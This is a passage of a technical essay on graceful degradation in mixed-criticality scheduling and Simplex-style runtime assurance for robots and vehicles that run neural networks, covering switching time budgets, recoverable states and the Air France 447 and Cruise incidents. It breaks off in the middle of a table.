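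5. **Shorten execution times.** It runs a smaller image network.
6. **Move tasks to a processor that has not changed mode.** A second onboard computer takes over route planning.
7. **Abandon tasks in a set order.** It stops the customer's live map first and door recognition last.

Letting started jobs finish often does not weaken the proof. Burns and Baruah point out that much of the analysis, including the simple formula for the mode change, already assumes that low-criticality jobs will finish if they arrived before the switch.

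A and B show how some of the other techniques differ. Suppose A has the higher priority and B overruns at time 4. If A's period doubles to 10, B still finishes by time 9. If A keeps its period but gets only 1 unit per job, B finishes at time 10, which is its deadline. If A instead drops to the lowest priority and B needs only 3 units, B finishes at time 5 and A's next job runs as usual. But if B needs all 7, it finishes at time 9, and A's next job misses its deadline because it needs 2 units and only 1 is left.

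Lowering A's priority uses all the spare time but guarantees A no service. A longer period or a smaller budget guarantees A some service but may leave the processor idle, because B will rarely need its maximum. Burns and Baruah suggest combining the two approaches by letting a job that has used up its reduced budget continue at the lowest priority. They also note that if software can change priorities while the system runs, an attacker might use that ability to undermine the critical tasks.

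### Fewer complete jobs or shorter ones

In *Uniprocessor Mixed-Criticality Scheduling with Graceful Degradation by Completion Rate*, Guo, Yang and colleagues argue for completing a guaranteed share of jobs. Their example is a controller that normally sends 100 updates a second and needs at least 25 to stay stable. Lengthening its period from 10 to 40 milliseconds gives the required average of 25 updates a second, but one job may finish at the start of its period and the next at the end, which leaves almost 80 milliseconds between updates. If the controller instead completes every fourth job within its original 10-millisecond window, the gap is at most 50 milliseconds.

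Their rule for choosing jobs is simple. Let $r$ be the required share and $a$ the number of jobs run since the switch. The scheduler runs the $b$-th new job if

$$a < r\,b$$

For $r = 0.25$, it runs one job and skips three. For $r = 0.4$, it runs one, skips one, runs one and skips two, then repeats. It never skips more than $\lceil 1/r \rceil - 1$ jobs in a row. A system that only had to meet a long-run average of 25% could drop thousands of jobs in a row.

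Guo and colleagues compared this approach with shortening every low-criticality job, using random task sets at 19 levels of load. When deadlines equalled periods, they could prove more task sets safe by shortening jobs. When deadlines were shorter than periods, they could prove more safe by completing a share of the jobs, but partly because the test for shortened jobs was designed for deadlines equal to periods and became more pessimistic when they adapted it. The results show that the stronger guarantee requires more processor capacity, but not which technique gives more useful service.

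Many neural networks produce their answer only in the last layer. If the scheduler stops such a network halfway, there is no usable result, so the designer has to run it less often or replace it with a smaller one.

### Abandoning tasks in order of importance

The system may not have to drop anything when an overrun is small. In *Incorporating The Notion of Importance into Mixed Criticality Systems*, Fleming and Burns calculate in advance how far an overrun can go before each low-criticality task has to stop. In one example, a critical task with the highest priority typically needs 2 units of time but might need 6. Two low-criticality tasks wait behind it, each with a deadline of 6. The more important one needs 1 unit and the other needs 2.

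If the critical task takes 3 units, all three tasks finish by time 6. If it is still running at time 3, the less important of the other two has to stop, but the more important one can wait until time 5. Under the 2011 rule, both would stop at time 2.

The benefit is smaller when a low-criticality task has a higher priority than the critical one, because stopping it late cannot recover the time it has already used. For this reason, two tasks of different importance have to stop at the same moment in another example. In random task sets with a typical load of 85%, the critical tasks could overrun by about 5% before the system had to drop anything.

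Dropping functions one at a time requires a running measure of how bad the problem is. A timer provides one when a task overruns. There is no comparable scale for a network's wrong answer about a traffic light, so a robot cannot wait to see how wrong its network is before it drops the next function.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Many tasks in a robot use each other's results, but the basic scheduling model treats tasks as independent. Stopping a camera task, for example, may leave an obstacle detector running without its input. Zou, Dai and McDermid warn in *Graceful Degradation with Condition- and Inference-aware for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling in Autonomous Systems* that a system may miss its safety goals if its scheduler ignores these dependencies.

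An essential task may depend partly on tasks that the system can shed. For example, object detection might combine a camera, a laser scanner and radar, and continue without the camera. The designer must ensure that at least one of these sources is essential. *Safety-Aware, Timing-Predictable and Resource-Efficient Scheduling for Autonomous Systems* (Zou, 2023) develops a method for handling such dependencies and illustrates it with a delivery robot.

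Zou represents the links as a Bayesian network, a set of tables that give the probability that each task's output is correct, depending on whether its inputs are. The score for the whole system is

$$U = \prod_{i \in K} P(\text{output } i \text{ is correct})$$

where $K$ is the set of key tasks. To test the effect of dropping a task, the method treats its output as wrong and recalculates the score. It then drops whatever leaves the highest score.

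In a worked example, the system can drop task P from one application and tasks Q and R from another. In poor light, dropping P leaves a score of 0.508, while dropping Q and R leaves 0.462, so the system drops P first. P's output is correct only 30% of the time in poor light, compared with 85% in good light. Calculated from Zou's tables, losing P lowers the score by about 5% in poor light and 14% in good light. The right order for dropping tasks can therefore depend on the conditions.

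The example also shows a weakness in the method, which ranks whole applications first and then the tasks within each. Dropping Q alone would leave 0.527, which is better than dropping P, but the method leaves that option out when it chooses the first task.

Zou simulated 2,100 systems and compared the method with dropping whole applications at a time. Averaged over only the systems that benefited, an extra 12.7% of the sheddable tasks survived at 60% load and an extra 15.0% at 90% load. The probabilities in the tables were random, but a real robot would need test data for each task under each kind of lighting.

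The system also has to signal to the remaining tasks which inputs they have lost. In Zou's design, a stopped task can send a message that marks its result as invalid, so the tasks that depend on it do not process an old image as if it were new.

### When authority is the scarce resource

All these techniques free processor time, which is what a late task needs. A robot that can no longer trust its vision network may need something else. In that case, the techniques don't meet the third premise for applying the scheduling results to AI, that giving up other functions frees what the fallback needs. The scarce resource is often authority, meaning what the robot is allowed to do based on an output that nobody can vouch for.

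Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at an 8-metre crossing after dark. The essential function is to avoid a collision. How well each possible response works depends on whether the robot is still on the kerb or already halfway across.

On the pavement, slowing down gives the fallback more distance and time. Halving the speed from 1.5 to 0.75 metres per second cuts the braking distance from 23 centimetres to about 6. But halfway across the road, the fallback depends on speed, because the robot still has 4 metres to go and halving its speed would keep it in the road for 5.3 seconds instead of 2.7.

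Restricting the robot to a smaller area can remove the need for the doubtful information. If the robot stays on the pavement, it does not have to read traffic lights, and its stopping routine can handle nearby obstacles. This works only if the robot is already in the permitted area or can get there without relying on the network, so the rule also has to specify how a robot in the middle of the road gets back to the pavement.

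The designer could instead restrict what the network's output permits. The robot would still stop when the network outputs red, but green would no longer be enough for it to leave the kerb. The network would keep running, so this would free no processor time, but a mistaken green alone could no longer send the robot in front of a bus. A robot already in the road could still leave it, which a ban on all movement would prevent.

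Switching to a simpler model frees processor time, which helps if the original network was too slow. Switching can also help if engineers can prove a bound for the smaller network. But if the problem is a bright panel next to the signal, a smaller network trained on the same images may make the same mistake. Similarly, when a service reroutes requests to another language model, that model may repeat the first one's mistake.

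Human confirmation supplies information that the robot lacks, but the whole fleet shares the operators' attention. Suppose 1,000 robots each make 10 crossings an hour, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. If the monitors flag 1% of crossings, the requests take 50 minutes of work an hour, which one operator can handle. If they flag half the crossings on a dark, wet evening, the fleet needs about 42 operators. The scheduling formulas allow for every critical task overrunning at once, and a staffing plan needs to make a similar allowance. A robot can queue for an operator while it is on the kerb, but it cannot wait even 30 seconds once it is halfway across.

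Asking an operator for help also changes which tasks are essential. In normal mode, live video may be a convenience that the robot can drop first, but the fallback needs the video once an operator has to check the traffic light. Bletsas and colleagues' option of adding tasks at the switch is useful here.

### Monitors, logs and the means of recovery

Stopping a task can cause problems later even if it causes none immediately. Suppose the robot turns off its camera processing to save power, but its light-level monitor uses the same images. The robot can no longer tell whether conditions have improved, so it must either stay in conservative mode or guess when to return to normal mode. Zou avoids this by placing the tasks that sense operating conditions in the high-criticality group, which the system never drops.

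Dropping a monitor can also invalidate the safety case for the components that keep running. If the vision network can still stop the robot but no longer has a monitor, it doesn't qualify for the lower assurance level that IEC 61508 allows for a monitored component.

Whether to drop logging is harder to decide. IEC 61508, as quoted by Esper and colleagues, gives error and event logging as an example of work that may have lower priority than system control. That is reasonable when a hardware failure leaves too little capacity for both. But a log of the switch may be the only evidence of why it happened and whether the fallback worked. Starship's account of what its robot did after the Tallinn collision relies on telemetry that a robot would not have if it stopped recording in conservative mode. A sensible compromise is to reserve enough capacity for a short local record of the trigger, the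 sensor readings and the robot's actions, and to postpone uploading the full video.

It can be equally easy to drop the means of recovery by mistake. Burns and Baruah propose using a low-priority background task to return the system to normal mode when the processor becomes idle. If the switch to conservative mode stopped every low-priority task, it would stop this one too, and the system would remain in that mode. Other tasks can do just enough work to resume quickly. In Zou's second scheduling method, a degraded camera task continues to receive new images without processing them, and signals this to the tasks that depend on it. This takes far less time than full processing, and the task recovers faster than if the system had shut it down.

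## How fast to switch

If a vehicle switches to its fallback too late, even full braking may not stop it in time. The fourth premise for applying the scheduling results to AI systems is that the fallback works from whatever state the system is in at the switch. Control engineers have turned this premise into a rule for the latest safe moment to switch.

### The Simplex architecture

The rule belongs to the Simplex architecture, which was about 20 years old when Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) extended it in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, runs the system in normal mode. It performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The baseline controller is a simpler and usually slower fallback, and in the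 traditional design engineers prove in advance that it keeps the system safe. The decision module checks the system at regular intervals and selects which controller's commands reach the motors and brakes.

The decision module only has to check whether the baseline controller could still cope with the result of the advanced controller's choice, not whether that choice is right. If a robot's network picks a foolish route along an empty pavement, the module can let it carry on, because the robot can still stop before it hits anything. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they update that controller. This helps greatly with neural networks, which developers often retrain. Zheng and colleagues put a Simplex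 layer at the base of their proposed design for machines that use large pretrained models.

The module still needs reliable measurements. If the distance sensor fails to detect the bus, the module will wrongly calculate that the robot can stop in time.

### Recoverable states

Failure can become unavoidable while a system is still in an allowed state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Its state is allowed because it has not hit anything, but the brakes can no longer prevent the crash. A state is recoverable if the fallback could take over at that moment and keep the system within the allowed states from then on.

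For a vehicle heading towards a stationary obstacle, the recoverable states are easy to calculate. Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed and $a$ the deceleration that the brakes provide. The vehicle can stop in time if

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) needs 40 metres to stop if it decelerates at 5 m/s², and 67 metres if a wet road cuts the deceleration to 3 m/s². The states from which the system can recover depend on the fallback and the conditions. The designer has to calculate them from the minimum deceleration that is guaranteed, not from a typical figure.

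Switching at the edge of this set is too late, because the vehicle keeps moving while the switch takes place. If the decision module lets the advanced controller continue, it cannot intervene until its next check, and the fallback then needs more time to take effect. Let $\tau$ be the longest total delay. The advanced controller may continue only if

1. every state that the system could reach within $\tau$ is allowed, and
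2. every state that it could be in after exactly $\tau$ is recoverable.

Phan and colleagues give this two-part test with $\tau$ equal to the time between decisions. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, uses a longer window. Its decision module runs every $\Delta$ units of time and checks that the system would stay safe for the next $2\Delta$ under any controller. The first $\Delta$ covers the wait until the next check, and the second gives the fallback, which also runs every $\Delta$, time to act.

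### The time budget

The same rule can be written as a budget:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transfer}} + t_{\text{recover}} \le t_{\text{harm}}$$

Detection time runs from the start of the problem to the alarm. Decision time includes any wait for the next check. Transfer time lasts until the fallback's commands take physical effect, and recovery time lasts until the danger is over. The right-hand side is the time left before harm if nothing changes.

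Suppose the vehicle at 20 metres per second takes 0.8 seconds to detect the problem, decide and transfer control. It covers 16 metres in that time, so it needs 56 metres in all.

| Step | Time at 20 m/s | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Decision | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Transfer | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| Recovery (braking) | 2.0 s | 40 m |
| Total | 2.8 s | 56 m |

The vehicle takes 4 seconds to stop, but because it slows down as it brakes, it covers only the distance it would cover in 2 seconds at full speed. If the designer calculates the time before harm from the current speed, the braking entry therefore has to be 2 seconds. At that speed, an obstacle 60 metres ahead is 3 seconds away, and the vehicle stops with 4 metres to spare. The monitor described earlier that took 2.8 seconds to accumulate enough evidence would use up the whole time budget before the brakes came on.

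Delay matters even more at low speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance travelled during the delay grows only in proportion to it. The delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second can brake to a stop in 23 centimetres, but a delay of 0.8 seconds adds 1.2 metres, so faster detection would help it far more than better brakes.

The figure of 56 metres also assumes that the advanced controller holds the vehicle's speed steady during the delay. A faulty controller might accelerate instead. At 2 m/s² for 0.8 seconds, the vehicle would travel 16.6 metres, reach 21.6 metres per second and then need 46.7 metres to brake, for a total of about 63 metres. The word "could" in the two-part test has to cover this case, because the designer cannot assume that the controller is working correctly when the system has just found a reason to switch away from it.

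### How much margin real robots need

Two sets of experiments with delivery-type robots show that recoverable states and delays are hard to estimate. In both, a robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path along a pavement.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, used a controller trained by reinforcement learning to steer a robot along a path, with a simple steering rule as the fallback. To find the states from which the fallback could recover, they simulated it from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. In the region where it always recovered, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. The robot could move 5 centimetres between decisions, so they set the switching limit 5 centimetres lower, at 0.631 metres.

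They then tested a deliberately undertrained network on a simulated course with square corners. The fallback reduced the largest deviation from 2.753 metres to 0.936 metres, which met the requirement but far exceeded the predicted 0.681. The random paths had not included such sharp turns, so the more than one million simulations had produced a typical-case estimate of the recoverable states, not a guaranteed bound.

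In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) replaced this sampling with a mathematical proof about the fallback. According to the proof, the decision module only had to look one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead, and this was enough in 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations. The researchers then injected faults into the controller of a real robot and varied how far ahead the module looked. The table adds up their results for three fallback arrangements on three circular paths.

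| Look-ahead | Largest deviation | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.50 s | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

Only the longest look-ahead, 15 times the theoretical one, was safe in every arrangement. The equations left out wheel slip, motor lag and acceleration limits, so the proof omitted part of the transfer time. Making the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average over 81,749 decisions. A time budget has to use the slowest decision, which took 4.13 milliseconds, almost 150 times the average but still under a tenth of the control period.

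The same experiments tested a choice between two fallbacks. One drove slowly and could recover from more states, while the other drove faster and usually recovered sooner. The learned controller could keep control as long as either fallback could recover. In simulation, the robot strayed 0.44 metres on average before a switch when both were available, compared with 0.41 with the slow fallback alone and 0.39 with the fast one. The gain was small, and on the real robot, all three violations at the half-second look-ahead occurred with the pair. Moving from one fallback to the other is an extra handover, which needs its own margin.

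With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the system also supervised a neural network that had learned to imitate a human driver. Over three runs on an outdoor course, the network needed about one brief intervention per run and never strayed more than 0.42 metres. Three runs are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that a competent network can stay mostly in control even with a generous margin.

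### What earlier switching costs

Even if half a second of look-ahead is barely enough, extending it to several seconds has drawbacks, one of which is lower speed. A vehicle that can see 56 metres ahead and loses 0.8 seconds to delay can safely travel at 20 metres per second. If it has to allow for 1.6 seconds of delay, its safe speed drops to about 17 metres per second.

Looking further ahead also causes more false alarms, because more things could happen in a longer time. A car that looks 2.8 seconds ahead can ignore a pedestrian standing 5 metres from the lane, who could walk only about 4.2 metres in that time, but a car that looks 4 seconds ahead has to brake, because the pedestrian could walk 6 metres.

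Switching early also gives control to a component that performs less well. In the 2025 experiments by Jäger and colleagues, the fallback drove at no more than 0.5 metres per second. On the course with square corners, it reduced the fully trained network's average speed from 0.73 to 0.49 metres per second. On a smooth course, where the fallback was hardly needed, the average barely changed. The rule for switching back, which is a separate design choice, kept the fallback in control for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch, so a single false alarm limited the speed for at least that long.

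### Switching late on purpose

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

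Auto GCAS has the structure of a Simplex system, with a human pilot as the advanced controller. It continually predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would take and compares it with a terrain map. When the predicted path, plus a buffer, touches the ground, the system takes over.

The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Pilots fly low on purpose, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. It can't protect them when it is off, so the designers needed to know how long it could wait before intervening.

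The researchers measured lateness by the "time available", which is the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From these tests, the researchers set the criterion at 1.5 seconds. If an automatic recovery starts with less time than that, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the recovery does not count as a nuisance.

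Switching this late is reasonable only because the recovery is so predictable. The F-16 system always uses the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull, and the ground doesn't move. A delivery robot has to predict what a bus driver will do, so the limit of what it can recover from is much less certain and it needs a larger margin.

Auto GCAS also explicitly follows the fourth premise. It does not start its manoeuvre if the aircraft is too slow, its nose is pitched too far above its direction of travel, or a supporting subsystem has failed, because the fallback might not work in those states or might make things worse. These exclusions leave gaps in the protection.

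### Immediate, bounded and phased changes

The transfer itself can follow one of three protocols, which Burns defines by what happens to the work already under way.

| Protocol | Old work | Start of the new mode |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The system suspends or aborts it | At once |
| Bounded | It finishes before the switch | After a wait of known maximum length |
| Phased | It finishes after the switch has begun | Within a known time, alongside the old work |

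An immediate change may still take some time, because if a stopped job had locked shared data that the new mode needs, the system has to free that data first. A bounded change avoids this problem by waiting until no old work remains, but the wait counts towards the transfer time. A phased change lets the fallback start sooner, but the processor may have more work during the change than in either mode.

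That extra load can appear even when a task's average demand stays the same. Burns gives the example of a task that changes from needing 6 units of processor time every 20 units to needing 3 every 10, which is 30% of the processor in both cases. But the last 6-unit job may still be unfinished when the first 3-unit job arrives, and the combined work can make other tasks miss their deadlines.

When a moving vehicle may be about to collide, control of the brakes and steering should pass to the fallback immediately. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle would travel 6 metres during a bounded wait of 0.3 seconds. Burns makes the same choice for a car with cruise control, where the change to collision avoidance is immediate, while changes between standby and speed control can be bounded or phased. The fallback should already be running so it needs no time to start. If the vehicle has several computers,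 the change cannot reach them all at the same instant, so the designer has to allow time for the slowest.

A bounded delay before switching suits a robot arm carrying a heavy part. Stopping the movement halfway could leave the part swinging, and two controllers should never drive the same joints at once. If the rest of the planned movement has already passed a collision check, the arm can complete it and come to rest before the fallback controller takes over. The arm also needs an immediate stop in case a person reaches into the workspace.

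For a batch of computations, such as a learned model sorting thousands of stored images overnight, switching in phases wastes the least work. Running jobs can finish, with their results marked for review, while new jobs go to the fallback. The extra load delays the batch but harms nobody. This approach works only while the results stay in storage, because if each result triggers a payment or a message, finishing the old jobs could spread the error.

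Sometimes two components have to switch together. Phan and colleagues describe a small rover whose mission planner sends it back to its last charging station when the battery runs low. The planner relies on the navigation software to use no more energy on the return trip than on the outward one. The fallback navigation controller guarantees this, but the advanced controller may not. If only the planner switched, the rover could run out of power on the way back.

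### Checking a plan instead of proving a controller

Traditional Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance, and for many systems no such proof exists. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking individual plans while the system runs. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
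2. The fallback builds a plan that starts with this command and ends in a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as standing still at the roadside.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out the proposed command.
4. If the plan fails, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

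Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, checking every half second, with an obstacle 60 metres ahead. The plan "continue for half a second, then brake" takes 50 metres, 10 to continue and 40 to brake, so it passes. Half a second later 50 metres remain, and the same plan just passes again. At 40 metres it fails, and the module carries out the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake. The vehicle stops exactly at the obstacle, so a real system would add a buffer.

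The safety proof is that if the system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another that has passed a correct check, it has a safe plan at every step, even if neither controller is reliable. A second theorem, on performance, shows that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the fallback finds such a plan, and the decision module accepts it.

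For AI systems, this changes the second premise, that whatever takes over has a guaranteed bound. The bound now has to hold only for one plan from one state, which is much easier to establish than a bound for every state. But the guarantee still depends on the simulation being accurate. If the real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones, a plan can pass the check and still end in a crash.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s flying across a circle towards one another. The fallback used neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft, and the decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while plan checking kept them all at least 1,602 feet apart. With four, both versions were safe, but the networks alone forced wide detours that kept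 the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. With plan checking, the aircraft flew far straighter paths and came no closer than 1,600 feet. With fifteen, two aircraft collided under the networks alone. Plan checking kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and the aircraft formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

The aircraft simulations had no wind or sensor errors, and the decision module used the same model that moved the simulated aircraft. Computing time could also be a problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time with one aircraft, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. One processor could therefore look about 110 seconds ahead for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds ahead for fifteen. If a check takes too long, the stored plan takes over, which keeps the system safe but interrupts the advanced controller unnecessarily.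 Simpler machines allow faster checks. For seven ground robots, a check that allowed for uncertain positions and speeds took about 1.5 milliseconds.

### Commands that are safe but ruin the task

A vehicle can remain safe at every moment and still lose any chance of finishing its mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) also require the mission to stay recoverable. Before the vehicle carries out a command, their monitor predicts the next few steps and rejects the command if the vehicle would become unsafe, skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use too much of its remaining budget.

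Each method was tested in 108 simulated drives with injected faulty commands. Without protection, 44% of the missions succeeded. A conventional Simplex monitor, which checked only the vehicle's physical safety, detected none of the mission faults and left the success rate at 44%. The mission-level monitor raised the rate to 73%.

Looking further ahead reduced the number of interventions here, whereas it increased them with the pedestrian. Extending the look-ahead from one step to four cut fallback activations from almost 17 per drive to about five and raised the mission success rate from 52% to 72%. With a one-step look-ahead, the monitor reacted when the mission was already close to failing, so it intervened repeatedly without fixing the problem. On drives without injected faults, the share of good commands that the monitor wrongly rejected rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, then fell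 to 2% at eight. Because this pattern is so uneven, it is weak evidence for any particular setting.

In all 30 missions that still failed, the fallback activated but could not rescue the mission. Detection was late or absent in only nine of them. The fallback could slow down and keep to its lane, but in dense traffic that was often not enough to get back on course. Fixing this required a fallback that could recover from more states, or a planner that avoided states where the fallback was useless, rather than a better monitor.

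### Handing control to a person

Many designs rely on a human as the fallback. A person can often handle situations that no simple program covers, but the designer has to measure how long the person takes to take over and include that delay in the time budget. The measurement should run from the alarm to the person's first adequate action, not just until they touch the controls. The people tested should be as distracted as they would be in normal work, since someone waiting for an alarm will respond unusually fast.

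The time allowed for a takeover should be based on slow takeovers rather than the average one. Suppose tests with a vehicle at 20 metres per second give a median takeover time of 3 seconds, and one takeover in a hundred lasts longer than 10. A distance based on the median allows 60 metres for the takeover and 40 for braking, which is too short for half of all takeovers. Covering 99% of them requires 200 metres for the takeover, or 240 in total. Testing can support such a figure but cannot guarantee it. If 300 independent takeovers all lasted less than 10 seconds, the statistical rule applied earlier to error-free crossings would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% last longer.

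Sometimes a person cannot take over at all. The instructor in Arizona raised the alarm three times, but the student was unconscious. A human can therefore be the sole fallback only if the system can safely wait however long the human takes to respond.

The practical solution is an automatic fallback that first brings the system to a state where it can safely wait for a person to intervene. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in circles that do not cross to give people time to intervene. The delivery robot's fallback has to move it off the crossing, because it can safely wait for an operator only on the pavement.

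## How abrupt mode changes fail

A system can switch to its fallback in time and still do harm, because the switch itself disrupts work in progress. Tasks A and B showed that a system can be safe in each mode and still miss a deadline while switching between them. Locks, half-written data, overlapping alarms and shared resources also cause problems during a change. In three well-documented cases (an airliner in 2009, a robotaxi in 2023 and a robotaxi fleet in 2025), the software detected a problem and responded, but the response relied on false assumptions.

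### Extra load while two modes overlap

During a phased change, a task can make other jobs late even if its share of the processor stays the same. In Burns's example, the task goes from needing 6 units of processor time every 20 to needing 3 every 10, which is 30% in both cases.

Suppose the changing task is a robot's obstacle tracker, which makes shorter but more frequent scans in conservative mode. A lower-priority motor-control task needs 10 units of processor time every 20 units, and each of its jobs must finish before the next arrives. In both modes, the total load is 80% and every motor-control job finishes within 16 units of arriving.

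If both tasks arrive at time 0 and the mode changes at time 1, the old tracker job runs until time 6. The first new tracker job, which arrived at time 1, runs from 6 to 9, and the next one runs from 11 to 14. By its deadline at time 20, the motor-control job has run for only 8 of the 10 time units it needs.

The remedy is to delay some of the new tasks. Burns describes an analysis that calculates how long each new task must wait before it starts, assuming the worst case, in which every old task has released a job just before the trigger. In this example, motor control finishes at time 19 if the first new tracker job waits until time 9. But until then the robot has to do without the faster scans, when it has just detected a reason for caution.

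Work from before the mode change can also remain after the jobs running when it was triggered have finished. A buffer of sensor readings may take several more jobs to clear, and messages may still be travelling between computers.

### Work that stops halfway

An immediate change avoids the overlap by stopping old jobs even if they are unfinished. Suppose a task stores the robot's position as two coordinates, and the scheduler stops it after it has written only one. The record now combines a new coordinate with an old one and may describe a place where the robot has never been. A fallback that steers by this record starts with an error. A lock would prevent this, but a stopped task that still holds the lock can block the fallback.

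Burns and Davis describe several remedies besides letting the task run until it releases the lock. Special memory hardware can restore a shared object to its state before the interrupted update. A locking protocol can ensure that only tasks of the same criticality directly block one another. Another design puts all shared data behind dedicated server programs, so only these programs and the protocol for accessing them need the highest level of assurance.

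Sometimes the system must abort a job, such as one stuck in an infinite loop. Burns distinguishes between a replacement that starts cold, with no relevant data, and one that starts warm, with data that the aborted task has updated. A warm start saves the time needed to rebuild that data, but the replacement also inherits any damage to it.

These methods repair only the computer's memory. They can't put a robot back on the kerb or recall payments a software agent has already sent.

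### A second trigger during the first change

While a system is moving from mode A to mode B, something may happen that calls for mode C. This case is difficult to analyse, and Burns reports that designers tend to avoid it by refusing any further mode change until the current one is complete.

Conservative modes make simultaneous mode changes harder to avoid, because a system also switches between planned phases. In Burns's example, a car with cruise control may move from speed control to collision avoidance just as a critical task overruns and triggers the conservative mode.

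Refusing a second mode change keeps the analysis simple, but the second alarm may be more serious than the first, or may be needed to correct a mistaken response to the first. A compromise is to accept a second alarm only if it leads to a more restrictive mode. The standard scheduling model works this way when it has more than two levels of criticality, since each further overrun can only move the system up a level. With five levels, the system can change mode at most four times before someone restarts it, and it cannot switch rapidly back and forth.

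### The cost of the switching machinery

Monitoring and switching also take processor time. When task B has priority and needs 9 units, it finishes one unit before its deadline. If monitoring and switching delay it by more than one unit, the guarantee fails.

In *Mixed-criticality runtime mechanisms and evaluation on multicores*, Sigrist, Giannopoulou and colleagues (2015) measured these overheads on a 60-core Intel Xeon Phi and a 4-core Intel Core i5. They ran artificial workloads and an avionics application under two schedulers, one of them a multicore version of EDF-VD. On chips with very many cores, the overheads could cause a "schedulability loss" of up to 97%.

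Burns and Davis summarise this as "overheads of up to 97%". The figure measures how much of the ability to guarantee deadlines is lost once the analysis includes the overheads, not how much processor time they use. If 100 workloads passed a test that ignored overheads, a 97% loss would leave only three that still passed once overheads were included.

That was the worst result, and both schedulers ran as ordinary programs outside the core of the operating system, which may have made them slower. Burns and Davis also cite a comparison in which two other mixed-criticality methods typically added only 0.3% overhead. The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict, but a designer can't assume that switching adds little overhead without measuring it on the intended hardware. Sigrist and colleagues recommend measuring the overhead early in the design and including it in the deadline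 analysis.

### Air France 447: a handover to an unprepared crew

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the causal sequence from the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigators. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the airspeed readings were temporarily inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. The pilots then made inappropriate control inputs that destabilised the flight path.

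The trigger was sound, since an autopilot that relies on contradictory airspeeds could be dangerous. But handing over control would work only if the crew could immediately fly the aircraft by hand without reliable speed readings. The captain had already left the cockpit, and according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither co-pilot had been trained to hand-fly the jet at high altitude or to fly with questionable airspeed readings, and neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

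The aircraft left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely, less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots did not recognise the stall or recover from it. According to AeroSafety World (2012), the descent from its cruising altitude of 35,000 feet to the sea took four and a half minutes.

Transferring control took longer than the time available. The problem with the probes also affected the fallback, because pilots need to know their airspeed as much as an autopilot does. The bad readings were temporary, but by the time they ended, the mode change had caused a new problem.

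The BEA made 25 recommendations, and their main theme, according to The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447*, was rethinking how much airline pilots depend on their computers. Better training makes pilots a more reliable fallback, but they get little practice at hand-flying when the automation nearly always works. A designer could also add an automatic step before the handover. For example, the aircraft could hold a fixed pitch and engine power, which don't depend on the airspeed readings, while the crew works out what has happened.

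### Cruise: a car that moved after it had stopped

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities regulator includes an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report's timelines.

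| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
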